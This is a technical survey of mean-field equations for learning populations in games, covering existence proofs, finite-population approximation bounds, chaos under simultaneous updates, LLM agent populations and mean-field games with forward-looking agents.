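*Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) uses a continuity equation for Cross learners, whose state is a mixed strategy. After playing s and getting a payoff r between 0 and 1, a Cross learner moves a fraction r of the way toward always playing s. On average, its probability π of playing A then follows the replicator dynamic, π′ = π(1 − π)(R_A − R_B).

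The log-odds y = log(π/(1 − π)) therefore change at rate R_A − R_B. This rate doesn't depend on π, so all learners with the same payoffs shift their log-odds by the same amount. If A stays better than B, every learner's probability of choosing A goes to 1, and the differences between their probabilities vanish. But differences can also persist. If A and B are two roads that are equally fast when each carries half the traffic, and half the drivers take A with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.8, then neither road is faster, so no driver's probability changes and the two groups stay different forever.

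In 2020, Hu and colleagues looked for steady states of Cross learning and found those in which every learner always plays the same strategy. Their calculation divides by the difference in payoffs, so it misses steady states where this difference is zero, such as the one for the two roads.

Differences in π also slow the population down, because the average of π(1 − π) is x̄(1 − x̄) minus the variance of π, where x̄ is the average of π. If A suddenly became better by 0.5, the drivers in the example would move toward it at an average rate of 0.08, compared with 0.125 if they had all started at 0.5.

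The constant differences make existence easy to prove, even with a continuum of types. In the threshold example, after rescaling payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and adjusting the unit of time, a learner with threshold θ that starts with log-odds y₀ has log-odds y₀ + c(t) − θt at time t, where c(t) is the integral of the aggregate share up to then. Therefore

c′(t) = ∫ 1/(1 + exp(−[y₀ + c(t) − θt])) μ(dy₀, dθ).

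This is an equation for the single number c. The right side changes by at most a quarter of any change in c, so it has exactly one solution, which determines the path of every learner. (Learners who start at 0 or 1 never change and just add a constant.)

Beliefs behave differently. In Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, agents use smooth fictitious play. They estimate the shares of another population playing each strategy from its average past play, and choose by softmax as if these estimates were correct. If an agent's initial belief b counts as much as λ observations, then

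b′ = (x̄ − b)/(λ + t + 1),

where x̄ is now the average play of the other population. Everyone observes the same x̄, so the difference between any two beliefs shrinks in proportion to 1/(λ + t + 1). The variance shrinks with the square of this, and for λ = 9 it falls to 1% of its initial value by time 90.

Differences in initial beliefs can still decide where the population ends up. In the stag hunt that Hu and colleagues study, hunting hare has a payoff of 1 against a hare hunter and 2 against a stag hunter, while hunting stag has payoffs of 0 and 4. Stag is therefore the better choice for anyone who believes that more than a third of the others hunt stag. They start two populations whose agents believe, on average, that 30% of the others hunt stag. Both populations end up hunting hare if beliefs vary little and stag if they vary a lot. For example, with a temperature of 0.1, 27% of agents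 hunt stag if they all expect 30% of the others to, so the average belief falls. If half expect 10% and half expect 50%, about 50% hunt stag, and the average belief rises. By the time the two groups' beliefs agree, all the agents prefer stag. In competitive games, by contrast, they prove that beliefs converge to the same equilibrium wherever they start.

Hu and colleagues' continuity equation can be reduced exactly to finitely many ordinary differential equations. An agent's belief at time t is its initial belief times (λ + 1)/(λ + t + 1), plus a term c(t) that is the same for everyone, so the distribution of beliefs keeps its shape while it shrinks and moves. The modeller only has to find c(t), by averaging the softmax choices over the initial beliefs. The resulting equations have Lipschitz continuous right sides, so the solution exists and is unique. Hu and colleagues don't prove that a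 solution exists. They consider the continuity equation too difficult to solve and approximate the population by the mean and variance of its beliefs.

*Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern for regret matching with softmax choice. Counting time from t = 1, the variance of regrets falls as 1/t², so by step 14 it should be about 0.5% of its initial value. In a simulation of a coordination game, the regrets in each population had gathered at a single point by then. In simulations of six games, with 100 agents per population and 50 runs each, average behaviour converged to the predicted equilibria.

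The derivation replaces each agent's current regret with the population average, although an agent's regret also depends on its own behaviour. This does no harm with softmax, because softmax choices depend only on the gaps between an agent's regrets for different strategies. The agent's own payoff enters all of these regrets equally, so it cancels out of the gaps. The gaps then follow the same kind of equation as beliefs, with the same exact reduction, which provides the existence proof that the paper lacks. The paper also extends its result to other choice rules, but the extension is less secure for the original regret matching rule, which depends on whether regrets are positive.

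Both papers report that, in contrast to their own results, differences between learners generally remain under Q-learning. But in the continuity equation for Q-learners with the same payoffs, these differences eventually disappear if the payoffs settle down, because softmax gives every strategy a positive probability and so all estimates approach the true payoffs. This can take a long time. At a temperature of 0.1, a learner whose estimate of A is 0.8 below its estimate of B plays A about once in 3,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs roughly 30,000 steps to correct most of a small error in its estimate of A. Random payoffs, such as those from individual opponents, can also keep producing new differences.

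Types can still differ after their beliefs converge. For example, fictitious players with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 come to hold the same beliefs, but they prefer different strategies when 60% of the population play A.

### Networks, changing environments and learners who anticipate each other

Learners may also change the game they are playing. Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, study Q-learners on a network who share a resource. Cooperation makes the resource grow, defection depletes it, and its level n, between 0 and 1, determines the payoffs. The state must therefore include n. If n changes at a rate that is Lipschitz continuous in n and the aggregate shares, the only change to the existence proof is that we guess the path of n as well as the path of the population.

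Wang and colleagues derive their equation without proving existence, and they simplify it in two ways. They replace a learner's neighbours with the population average, and they also replace its own probability of playing s with the average probability:

v_s = α x̄_s (R_s − q_s).

Under the simplified equation, all learners correct their estimates at the same speed. In the population with Q-value gaps of 3 and −1, both groups would update their estimates of the first strategy as if they played it 61% of the time, but learners with a gap of 3 actually play it 3.5 times as often as those with a gap of −1. The equation therefore makes differences between learners disappear too evenly.

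The equation still predicts the averages well. On four kinds of network, with an average of 4 to 16 neighbours per agent, the typical error in the cooperation rate and the resource level was on the order of 0.01. The error generally fell as the population or the number of neighbours grew. These tests don't show whether the equation also predicts the spread of Q-values well.

One of the paper's results depends on how it updates the resource. When the resource responds very quickly, it can run out in the first round and never recover, even in a version of the game where scarcity encourages cooperation. Suppose the resource level n starts at 0.5, 20% of agents cooperate, and n changes by 10n(1 − n)(2 × 0.2 − 0.8) in a round. The change is −1, so the update rule sets n to 0, where it stays. If n changed continuously at the rate given by this formula, it would fall to about 0.018 after one unit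 of time and could recover once more than a third of the agents cooperated.

Some learners take into account that others are learning too. One algorithm, LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), adjusts an agent's behaviour in anticipation of its opponent's next learning step. In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026) simulated populations of 200,000 agents who met in random pairs and used either LOLA or ordinary policy gradients, which adjust choice probabilities toward higher payoffs. LOLA promoted cooperation in a stag hunt, delayed cooperative outcomes in a hawk-dove game, and reduced the variety of strategies in rock-paper-scissors.

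Random pairs fit the existence proof if a meeting between learners in states z and z′ moves the first at a velocity g(z, z′). The learner's average velocity is then

v(z, μ) = ∫ g(z, z′) μ(dz′).

If g is Lipschitz continuous in both states, then v is also Lipschitz continuous, with changes in the population measured by Wasserstein distance. LOLA learners can meet this condition. They anticipate an opponent's next learning step, which depends only on the two agents' current states, so they need no further memory. For example, g is smooth if both agents choose by softmax and the learning steps are gradients of their expected payoffs.

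## Checking the equation against a finite population

In a finite population, the shares also move at random. Kurtz proved in 1970 that, if the velocity is Lipschitz continuous, the shares converge over any fixed period to the solution of the mean dynamic as the number of agents N grows. How large N has to be depends on the length of the period and on how strongly the equation magnifies small errors.

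### How far N agents stray from the trajectory

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, give an explicit bound. In their model, one randomly chosen agent gets a chance to switch every 1/N units of time. Let D be the largest gap, at any time up to T, between the population's shares and those on the trajectory from the same starting state. If N is large enough, then

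P(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2m e^(−cε²N), with c = e^(−2LT) / [8T(√2 + v)²].

Here m is the number of independent shares (one if there are two strategies), L is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity, and v is the velocity's maximum length. The chance of a gap larger than ε therefore falls exponentially as N grows.

The proof splits each step of the population into its expected value, which the equation reproduces, and a random remainder. The remainder averages zero whatever happened before, and it is never larger than (√2 + v)/N. The NT remainders up to time T mostly cancel, so their sum is typically of order √(T/N). But each remainder also shifts the state, which changes all later velocities and can magnify the error by a factor of up to e^(LT).

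A modeller needs four times as many agents to halve ε with the same confidence. Extending the period from 1 to 3 requires about 164 times as many agents if L = 1, almost entirely because of the exponential factor.

The theorem does not cover identical best responders, because their velocity jumps. In the threshold example, however, the expected change in the aggregate share x̄ is Lipschitz continuous with L = 1, so the same proof works for x̄. (The chance of a switch still depends on who plays what, so x̄ is not a Markov chain on its own, as *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* points out for a similar model. But the proof needs only the expected change.)

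The bound is very loose. For 10,000 agents, it puts the chance of straying by 0.05 within one unit of time at no more than 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet if half of every type starts with A, the standard deviation of x̄ at time 1 is only about 0.009, so a gap of 0.05 would be nearly six standard deviations. For a million agents, the bound is less than one in a million. The bound is useful for proving convergence, but a few simulation runs are a better guide to how many agents are enough.

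Benaïm and Weibull show that their results also hold if agents revise at times set by independent Poisson clocks. However, they assume that the switching probabilities stay the same as N grows, which rules out agents who optimise in small groups and imitate in large ones.

### When the types are a random sample

Benaïm and Weibull give all agents in the same role the same preferences and leave varied populations to future work, although they note that their method does not require identical preferences. With finitely many types in fixed proportions, the strategy shares within each type become extra coordinates of the state. These shares are noisier than the aggregate shares. A type that makes up 1% of 10,000 agents has 100 members, and if each independently plays A with probability one half, the share of A within the type has a standard deviation of 0.05.

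Drawing the types at random adds another error. Suppose a modeller draws 10,000 thresholds uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8. The fraction below 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.005. If that fraction is 0.505, the middle rest point moves from 0.5 to about 0.4925, and a population that starts at 0.5 tends to drift toward A. If half of every type plays A at the start, about 95% of runs with these thresholds would end with everybody playing A. Repeating the run with the same thresholds does not average the error away. The modeller should draw new thresholds for each run or space them evenly.

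This error also vanishes as N grows. For 10,000 agents, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a probability below 0.07% that the sampled fraction of agents who prefer A differs from the true fraction by more than 0.02 at any value of x̄.

With a continuum of types, the choice of distance matters again. No two sampled agents have the same threshold, so the population's distribution consists of N points, each with mass 1/N. Its total variation distance from any joint distribution with a density over types is 2, however large N is. An existence proof in total variation therefore doesn't justify using the equation to approximate a finite population. Justifying the approximation requires a distance that treats nearby types as close, such as the Wasserstein distance.

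### Propagation of chaos

Kurtz's theorem concerns shares, whereas propagation of chaos concerns individual agents. If agents start out independent, any fixed number of them remain nearly independent when N is large, even though all of them respond to one another. "Chaos" here means statistical independence, as in Boltzmann's assumption that the molecules of a gas behave independently. Kac introduced the term, and McKean proved the property for a class of randomly moving particles.

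Each agent responds to the empirical distribution of the whole population, in which any other agent has weight 1/N. If this distribution is close to a deterministic one, then in effect each agent responds to a known path of payoffs, and its random outcomes are independent of the other agents'.

A common proof pairs every agent with an imaginary twin. The twin has the same starting state and random shocks, but responds to the solution of the limiting equation instead of the actual population. The twins are independent because none of them affects another, so by the law of large numbers their empirical distribution is close to the solution. An agent and its twin differ only because of this small error and the existing gaps between other agents and their twins. If all responses are Lipschitz continuous, the gaps stay small over a fixed period.

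Baldi and Morandotti (2025), in *Well-Posedness and Propagation of Chaos for Multi-Agent Models with Strategies*, do this for agents who each have a position in space and a mixed strategy. The position drifts and receives random shocks (diffusion), while the strategy changes without shocks of its own. The drift, the size of the shocks and the change in strategy can all depend on the empirical distribution of positions and strategies. The strategy could be, for example, an agent's degree of leadership, from pure follower to pure leader, which changes as the agent moves through a crowd.

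Baldi and Morandotti prove that the system of N agents and the limiting equation each have a unique solution, and that the N-agent solution converges to the limiting one as N grows. They assume that all the rules are Lipschitz continuous, that starting positions have finite variance, and that the strategy rule never makes a probability negative. The set of pure strategies can be infinite. They use a weak measure of distance between strategies, under which the space of signed measures is missing some limits, so they work in a larger space that includes those limits.

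The theorem can also cover a continuum of types if we treat an agent's type as a fixed coordinate of its position. This requires neighbouring types to respond similarly, so it works for smooth rules such as logit choice with varied thresholds, but not for exact best responses.

The agents must start out independent of one another. If a coin toss decides whether 30% or 70% of all agents begin with A, adding agents does not remove the uncertainty, because the population still follows one of two trajectories and the equation cannot predict which.

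### Leaving an unstable state

In the threshold example with best responders, a trajectory that starts at 0.5 stays there. A finite population also stays there if it is already sorted, with the types below 0.5 playing A and the rest playing B, because nobody wants to switch. But if half of every type plays A, agents switch in both directions until they are sorted, and the two flows do not match exactly. The imbalance has about the same effect as an initial deviation of 1/(2√N), which is 0.005 for 10,000 agents.

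Deviations from 0.5 grow as e^(2t/3), so a deviation of 0.005 reaches 0.3 at about t = 6.1. By then x̄ is 0.8 or 0.2, and all agents prefer the same strategy. For a million agents, the typical deviation is 0.0005, which reaches 0.3 at about t = 9.6. The equation therefore stays accurate for only 3.5 more units of time with a hundred times as many agents.

This is consistent with Kurtz's theorem, because for any fixed T, a large enough population stays near 0.5 until T, but no population is large enough for every T. *Convergence of Markov processes near saddle fixed points* proves a general version of this result for rest points that attract in some directions and repel in others. Over a fixed period, the random deviations are of order 1/√N. The process follows a solution that leaves the rest point around time (1/(2λ)) log N, where λ is the rate at which deviations grow. Here λ is 2/3, so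 this time is 0.75 log N.

The agents are no longer independent at that stage. If one agent with threshold 0.7 switches to A because x̄ has passed 0.7, we can infer that nearly everyone will soon play A.

A similar problem arises when a new strategy starts with a handful of agents. *On the emergence of random initial conditions in fluid limits* (Barbour, Chigansky and Klebaner, 2015) studies populations that start out tiny compared with their environment's capacity. Over a fixed period, the solution of the limiting equation stays at zero. But at suitable later times that increase with the capacity, the process follows the same equation from a random starting point.

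Suppose that one agent in a large population of imitators discovers a strategy that earns 0.5 more than the old one, and that agents copy better strategies at a rate equal to the gain. After time t, the number of adopters is about e^(0.5t) times an exponentially distributed random number with mean 1. In the luckiest tenth of runs, the strategy reaches a 1% share at least 6 units of time earlier than in the unluckiest tenth. This gap does not shrink as the population size N grows, because it arises from chance while there are only a few adopters. The equation can therefore predict the shape of the adoption curve, but not when the strategy will spread.

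### The long run

Near a stable state, the approximation stays accurate for much longer. Benaïm and Weibull prove that a population that starts near an attractor of the equation stays near it for a time that grows at least exponentially with N. Identical logit agents with threshold 0.5 and noise 0.1 have two stable states, and in each almost everybody plays the same strategy. The expected time before the population moves from one to the other grows roughly as e^(0.564N), so adding ten agents multiplies it by about 280.

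A finite population may still eventually leave the equilibrium that the mean dynamic approaches. Suppose that two roads are equally fast when each carries half the traffic, and that drivers who find their trip disappointing copy a randomly chosen driver. If their standards vary in the right way, the mean dynamic is a version of the replicator dynamic, and traffic approaches an even split. But in any finite population, chance eventually puts everybody on the same road, and they stay there forever because nobody is left on the other road to copy. This takes so long in a large population that it hardly matters in practice, but it makes the order of the limits important. If the population size N goes to infinity first, traffic stays evenly split over any fixed period, but if time goes to infinity first, one road ends up empty for every N.

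Logit agents can always return to an abandoned strategy, so they never get stuck. In the long run, a large population of them spends almost all its time near the rest points and other states to which the equation's trajectories keep returning. If one attractor is harder to leave than to reach, in a sense that Benaïm and Weibull make precise, the population spends almost all its time there. This condition does not favor either strategy in the threshold example, because A and B are symmetric.

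### Fluctuations in mixed populations

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi use an approximation theorem by Roth and Sandholm for differential inclusions, such as the mean dynamic of conformists with only a few different thresholds. They show that over any fixed period, a large population of conformists, nonconformists and imitators of the highest earners stays close to some solution of the inclusion with high probability. If several solutions start from the same state, the theorem does not determine which one the population follows.

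Finite populations of this kind can fluctuate forever. In one example in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, 40% of the agents are nonconformists with threshold 0.885, and the rest are conformists in five groups, one of which has threshold 0.89. In simulations with 30 to 3,840 agents, and 100 runs for each size, the highest and lowest long-run shares of A-players moved closer together as the population grew and finally merged.

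Population size matters because the two thresholds are close together. Nonconformists stop joining A once its share is above 0.885, and conformists start joining once it is above 0.89. With 30, 60 or 120 agents, no possible share lies between these thresholds, so when the share passes 0.885, conformists join as well, which drives nonconformists out again. With 240 agents, the share can be 213/240 = 0.8875, which lies between the thresholds, so nobody wants to switch.

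For both kinds of mixture, the papers prove that fluctuations in the share of A-players shrink to zero with probability one as N grows. Small fluctuations may remain at every finite N, but the population spends almost all its time close to equilibria. The proofs assume that each group keeps its proportion of the population as N grows. As before, no threshold may equal a share of A-players that could arise if, within each group, everyone played the same strategy. With imitators, the highest payoff any type could get from A must also differ from the highest any type could get from B at every such share.

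The 2026 paper by Aghaeeyan and Ramazi illustrates the result with people who can schedule and cancel free flu shots. Imitators make up 69% of the population, nonconformists 19% and conformists 12%. Enrolment fluctuates visibly in a population of 100, and less in populations of 200 and 400. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi conclude that large swings in real enrolment would probably come from outside causes, such as outbreaks, policy changes or supply problems. This inference assumes that people respond one at a time to the overall share enrolled. The theorem does not apply if people respond mainly to their friends, and *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* leaves that case open.

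### Simultaneous updates and chaos

When all agents update at once, even an infinite population can behave quite differently from its differential equation. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, study drivers who choose between two roads whose costs are proportional to their traffic. Each type of driver has its own starting probability x of taking the first road and its own learning rate a. After every round, all drivers multiply their odds x/(1 − x) by

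e^(−a(x̄ − b)),

where b is the share on the first road at which both roads cost the same.

If all learning rates have an upper limit below 8, every type's probability converges, and total traffic on the first road approaches b. The types can settle at many combinations of probabilities, depending on where they started. But if b is not one half and all learning rates are high enough, traffic becomes chaotic, meaning that there are cycles of every length and many pairs of paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. In one example, 999 types have learning rates from 6 to 42, and their probabilities change irregularly from round to round.

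The cause is overshooting. Suppose b = 0.3, all drivers have a learning rate of 20, and 40% take the first road. In the next round 8% take it, and in the round after that 87% do. With a learning rate of 4, the share falls from 40% to 31% in one round.

The number 8 comes from the odds rule. As with Cross learners, a single number s determines the whole population. Each driver's log-odds are their starting value minus a·s, and s changes by x̄ − b in each round. Because x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, a small error in s changes x̄ by at most a/4 times that error. This change corrects s in the next round. If a is below 8, the correction is less than twice the error, so any overshoot is smaller than the original error.

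The corresponding differential equation, s′ = x̄(s) − b, converges for any learning rates. The jumps past b depend on simultaneous updates as well as high learning rates. If only a tiny random fraction of drivers updated in each round, each update would still move x̄ toward b, but x̄ could no longer jump past it.

Averages over time remain predictable even in the chaotic case. Bielawski and colleagues prove that average traffic on the first road converges to b and that the two roads have the same average cost. Drivers are still worse off than in equilibrium, because more of them are on a road when it is crowded. In suitable units, the cost per driver is b(1 − b) + (x̄ − b)², so any deviation of x̄ from b raises it. If b = 0.3 and traffic alternates between 0.1 and 0.5, the average driver's cost is 19% higher than in equilibrium.

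### Varying N, the step size and the grid of types

A modeller who has both a simulation and an equation can find out which approximations matter by changing them one at a time.

Over a fixed period, the typical gap between the equation's solution and the finite population should halve when N quadruples. Simulations in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* confirm this rate for agents who revise whole policies. If the gap stops shrinking as N grows, the remaining error has another cause, such as a missing type or agents who do not act independently. The modeller should also look at individual runs, because their average can be misleading. In the threshold example, runs that start at 0.5 split into two groups, and their average stays near 0.5 long after every population has moved away from that value.

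The step size affects both the numerical solution and a simulation in which agents revise in ticks. In the threshold example with best responders, if x̄ starts at 0.505, its exact deviation from 0.5 at time 6 is 0.273. The usual step-by-step method gives 0.158 with steps of 0.5 and 0.240 with steps of 0.1. A simulation in which 10% of the agents revise in each tick has the same error as the method with steps of 0.1, even with infinitely many agents. The modeller can remove this error by halving the step until the answer stops changing. But if the real agents update all at once, the step is part of the model, and the modeller should keep it and drop the differential equation.

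The grid of types has to become finer as N grows. If K equal groups replace the uniform thresholds, with K even, 0.5 becomes falsely stable within a distance of 0.3/K. This false stability hides the random departure from 0.5 unless 0.3/K is much smaller than the typical deviation of 1/(2√N). K should therefore be well above 0.6√N, which is 60 for 10,000 agents and 600 for a million. Shifting all thresholds by half the distance between groups is another quick test, since a real rest point should barely move.

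### Populations of language models

Researchers now apply the same methods to populations of AI agents that run on large language models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) derives a mean-field equation for agents who choose between two words and remember past rounds. The state consists of the share x_k of agents with each possible memory k. At a rest point,

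x_k = ∑_i ∑_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that a meeting between agents with memories i and j produces memory k. Multiplying x_i by x_j assumes that the memories of two partners are independent, which is what propagation of chaos is supposed to ensure.

In most cases, the equation leads to a consensus in which all memories contain only one of the words. For a few combinations, such as "old" and "young" among agents running on Llama models, the population stays mixed, and simulations of finite populations show the same. *Indirect tipping* (2026) examines how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention. In small populations, the required size can vary substantially from run to run, but this variation shrinks as N grows, and mean-field predictions become accurate.

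These results support the equation for large populations, but only if agents follow the same rule at every size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and García in which a language model sees its peers' opinions and adopts the first of two with probability

½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the share of peers who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. A lasting majority requires β to be above 1. With β = 1.5, for example, about 93% of the population ends up agreeing. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents running on Llama-3-70B could reach consensus only in groups of up to about 50, while the limit for more capable models was at least around 1,000.

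*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* proves that random fluctuations cannot produce such a limit. The limit exists only if β falls below 1 as the group grows, which the paper attributes to how models perceive large groups. The switching rule then depends on N, which Benaïm and Weibull's theorem does not allow. A modeller who tests an equation by varying N should therefore keep what each agent sees the same, for example by showing it 20 randomly chosen peers at every population size.

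Agents that run on different models may also be less varied than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Agreement is higher between models that share a developer or architecture, are similar in size, or are more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of these forecasts may reflect answers that leaked into the training data.

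These correlations are across questions, so they are evidence of shared biases. A modeller who knows such a bias can include it in the switching rates, and the agents may still be independent given the current state. Copies of one model can make independent choices if each samples its answers separately. But a bias the modeller doesn't know about will not average out as N grows.

A population built on a few shared models can behave like a much smaller or less varied one, although this is an inference from these studies and not a finding of any of them. Copies with the same model and the same instructions form an atom in the type distribution. If they also answer without randomness, they all change their preferred strategy at the same moment. When every agent in the threshold example has threshold 0.5, a population that starts near one half reaches 0.8 or 0.2 by about t = 0.9, whether it has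 10,000 agents or a million. With varied thresholds, this took until t = 6.1 or 9.6.

Copies may also err together, for instance when they all receive the same misleading message or when the developer updates the model. If each of N agents plays A with probability one half and any two choices have correlation r, the variance of the share playing A is

¼[1/N + (1 − 1/N) r].

With 10,000 agents and r = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.05 instead of 0.005, as if there were only about 100 independent agents. Adding agents would barely reduce it. To detect this, a modeller can restart the population many times from the same state, with fresh messages and random draws each time, and measure how the variance of the shares after a short period depends on N. If the variance levels off instead of falling as 1/N, the agents share a source of randomness, and the model must include it as a common random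 input.

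## Proving existence when agents plan ahead

In the models so far, agents follow short-sighted switching rules, so the present state of the population determines its velocity. But people who expect a messaging service to grow may join before it is worth using. Their choices today depend on the distribution they expect later, which in turn depends on what everybody does now. Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Malhamé and Caines, introduced mean-field games in the 2000s to describe large populations of such agents. Each agent chooses a plan for the period from time 0 to T that maximises its expected total payoff, given the path it expects the population to follow. In equilibrium, these plans together produce that path.

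### Two equations that run in opposite directions

Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2012), in *Continuous time finite state mean field games*, derive the equations for finitely many strategies. In a simple case, an agent playing s gets a payoff of π_s(x) per unit of time and a final payoff of g_s(x(T)), where x lists the share of agents playing each strategy. The agent can switch to another strategy at any rate a, which reduces its payoff by a²/2 per unit of time.

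Let v_s(t) be the most that an agent playing s at time t can expect to earn from then on. Trying to switch to r at rate a brings an expected gain of a(v_r − v_s) per unit of time, minus the cost a²/2. The best rate is therefore [v_r − v_s]₊, and the net gain is half its square. This gives an equation for the values,

v_s′ = −π_s(x) − ½ ∑_r [v_r − v_s]₊², with v_s(T) = g_s(x(T)),

and one for the shares,

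x_s′ = ∑_r x_r [v_s − v_r]₊ − x_s ∑_r [v_r − v_s]₊, with x(0) given.

The second equation is the mean dynamic of the Smith protocol, with values in place of current payoffs. It runs forward from a known starting distribution, while the values are computed backward from the end because a strategy's value now depends on its value later.

The right sides of both equations are Lipschitz continuous as long as the values stay bounded and payoffs are Lipschitz continuous. If we knew v(0), the Picard–Lindelöf theorem would give exactly one solution. But we know only how v(T) depends on x(T), and when conditions apply at opposite ends, Lipschitz continuity doesn't guarantee that a solution exists or is unique. For example, the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x with x(0) = 0 have the solutions x = c sin t and y = c cos t for any constant c. Every c satisfies y(π/2) = 0, but none satisfies y(π/2) = 1.

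### Existence as a fixed point over paths

Gomes and colleagues start with a guess for the whole path of distributions x(t) from time 0 to T. Because x(t) is then known, the backward equation has exactly one solution. The resulting values determine the switching rates, and the forward equation with these rates gives a new path. They look for a path that this procedure leaves unchanged, which is an equilibrium.

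To show that one exists, they first bound the values. No plan can earn more than the highest payoffs allow, and doing nothing guarantees at least the lowest, so the values and the switching rates have bounds that don't depend on the guess. Every new path is therefore Lipschitz continuous with the same constant Λ. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the set of all paths with this constant is compact. It is also convex, and the procedure maps it continuously into itself, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. (The paper cites Brouwer's theorem, but a set of paths is infinite-dimensional and needs Schauder's extension of it.)

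Unlike the Picard–Lindelöf argument, this one doesn't show that repeated guessing converges, or that there is only one equilibrium.

### Two ways to get uniqueness

Over a short period, agents have little time to act on their forecasts, so a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the resulting path. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the path it produces then converges to a single equilibrium. *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games* (2017) uses this argument to prove uniqueness for short periods. *Finite State Mean Field Games with Common Shocks* (2024) does the same for populations hit by shocks that affect everybody, and notes that this iteration can also compute the equilibrium.

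For longer periods, the usual condition is Lasry–Lions monotonicity. In terms of payoffs, it requires

∑_s (x_s − y_s)(π_s(x) − π_s(y)) ≤ 0 for all distributions x and y,

and the same for the final payoffs g. Strategies must on the whole become less attractive as more agents adopt them, as in the negative semidefinite games discussed earlier. *Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game* (2010) interprets the condition as a penalty on crowded states.

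Suppose there are two equilibria from the same start, one with plan P and path x, the other with plan Q and path y. Against the path x, P earns at least as much as Q. Against y, Q earns at least as much as P. Add the two inequalities. The cost of switching under a given plan is the same against either path, so it cancels, which leaves

∫₀ᵀ ∑_s (x_s − y_s)(π_s(x) − π_s(y)) dt + ∑_s (x_s(T) − y_s(T))(g_s(x(T)) − g_s(y(T))) ≥ 0.

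By monotonicity, the left side is at most 0, so it must equal 0. Neither of the two original inequalities can then be strict, so Q is also a best plan against x. Because the switching cost is strictly convex, there is only one best way to behave against a given path, and the two equilibria are therefore the same.

The cancellation fails if the population affects how easily agents can switch, for example when a crowded service delays new registrations. *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for uniqueness in such games over periods of any length.

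### A coordination reward and a congestion reward

Suppose agents choose between two messaging services, A and B, and care only about which service everyone is on at time T. An agent's final payoff is the share of the population on its own service minus the share on the other. If the share on A ends at x̄, being on A is worth 4(x̄ − 0.5) more than being on B. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues solve this game explicitly in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018).

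Let T = 2 and let half the population start on A. If everybody expects A to end with 93.3% of the population, being on A will be worth 1.73 more than being on B at time T. At time 0 the advantage is only 0.63, because B-users still have time to switch. B-users therefore switch at a rate that rises from 0.63 to 1.73, and 87% of them have switched by the end. That puts 93.3% of the population on A, as expected. Expecting 6.7% is also self-fulfilling, by symmetry, and so is expecting 50%, in which case nobody moves.

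If agents are instead rewarded for avoiding the crowd, each agent's final payoff is the share on the other service minus the share on its own. The table compares the final shares on A for T = 2.

| Share on A at the start | Coordination reward | Congestion reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7%, 50% or 93% | 50% |
| 70% | 11%, 43% or 96% | 54% |

When agents plan ahead, every starting point with some agents on each service has three equilibrium paths, because a majority on A can still collapse if everybody expects it to. Identical best responders had several trajectories only if they started exactly at the tie.

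The number of equilibria depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. With a coordination reward and an even start, raising the forecast slightly above 50% raises the final share by 2T times as much. If T is at most one half, the final share equals the forecast only at 50%, so the equilibrium is unique. If T is larger, the two are also equal at one forecast above 50% and one below, so there are three equilibria. With a congestion reward, a higher forecast lowers the final share, so the two can be equal at only one forecast, whatever T is.

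Rewards that accrue throughout the period can produce even more equilibria. *On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (Hajek and Livesay, 2019) describes a game called "follow the crowd", in which each agent incurs a continuous penalty equal to the share of others in the opposite state. Near an even split, the equations reduce to the pair x′ = y, y′ = −x above. From an even start, there is one equilibrium for T up to π/2, then three, and two more each time T grows by π, which makes seven at T = 10. In some of them, the majority gathers in one state and later moves to the other. If agents also switch at random at a rate of at least one half, the even split is the only equilibrium.

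With finitely many agents, both games have a unique equilibrium among symmetric plans that respond to the current numbers in each state. Such plans can be computed backward from time T, with one solution at each step. Cecchin and colleagues prove that, as the population grows, its behaviour approaches the path on which the initial majority keeps growing. A large population that starts with 70% on A therefore ends near 96%. Their error bound for individual agents shrinks as 1/√N but grows without limit as the starting split approaches even.

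Hajek and Livesay conjecture that the limits of finite games are the equilibria that are stable under repeated guessing. The example of Cecchin and colleagues shows that stability isn't sufficient. The path from 70% to 11% is also stable, because an error in the forecast shrinks to about a third of its size in each round, but large finite populations don't follow that path.

### Types as coupled populations

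With finitely many types, each type has its own pair of equations, and the payoffs couple the pairs. With a continuum of types, there is one pair for every type θ, with values v_s(θ, t) and shares x_s(θ, t).

The set of joint strategy distributions is not compact in total variation, but if payoffs depend only on the aggregate shares x̄, the existence proof can start from a guessed path of x̄ alone. Given that path, we can solve each type's backward equation separately, then its forward equation, and average over types to get a new path of x̄. If switching rates have a common bound, these paths again form a compact set, so the fixed-point argument works as before.

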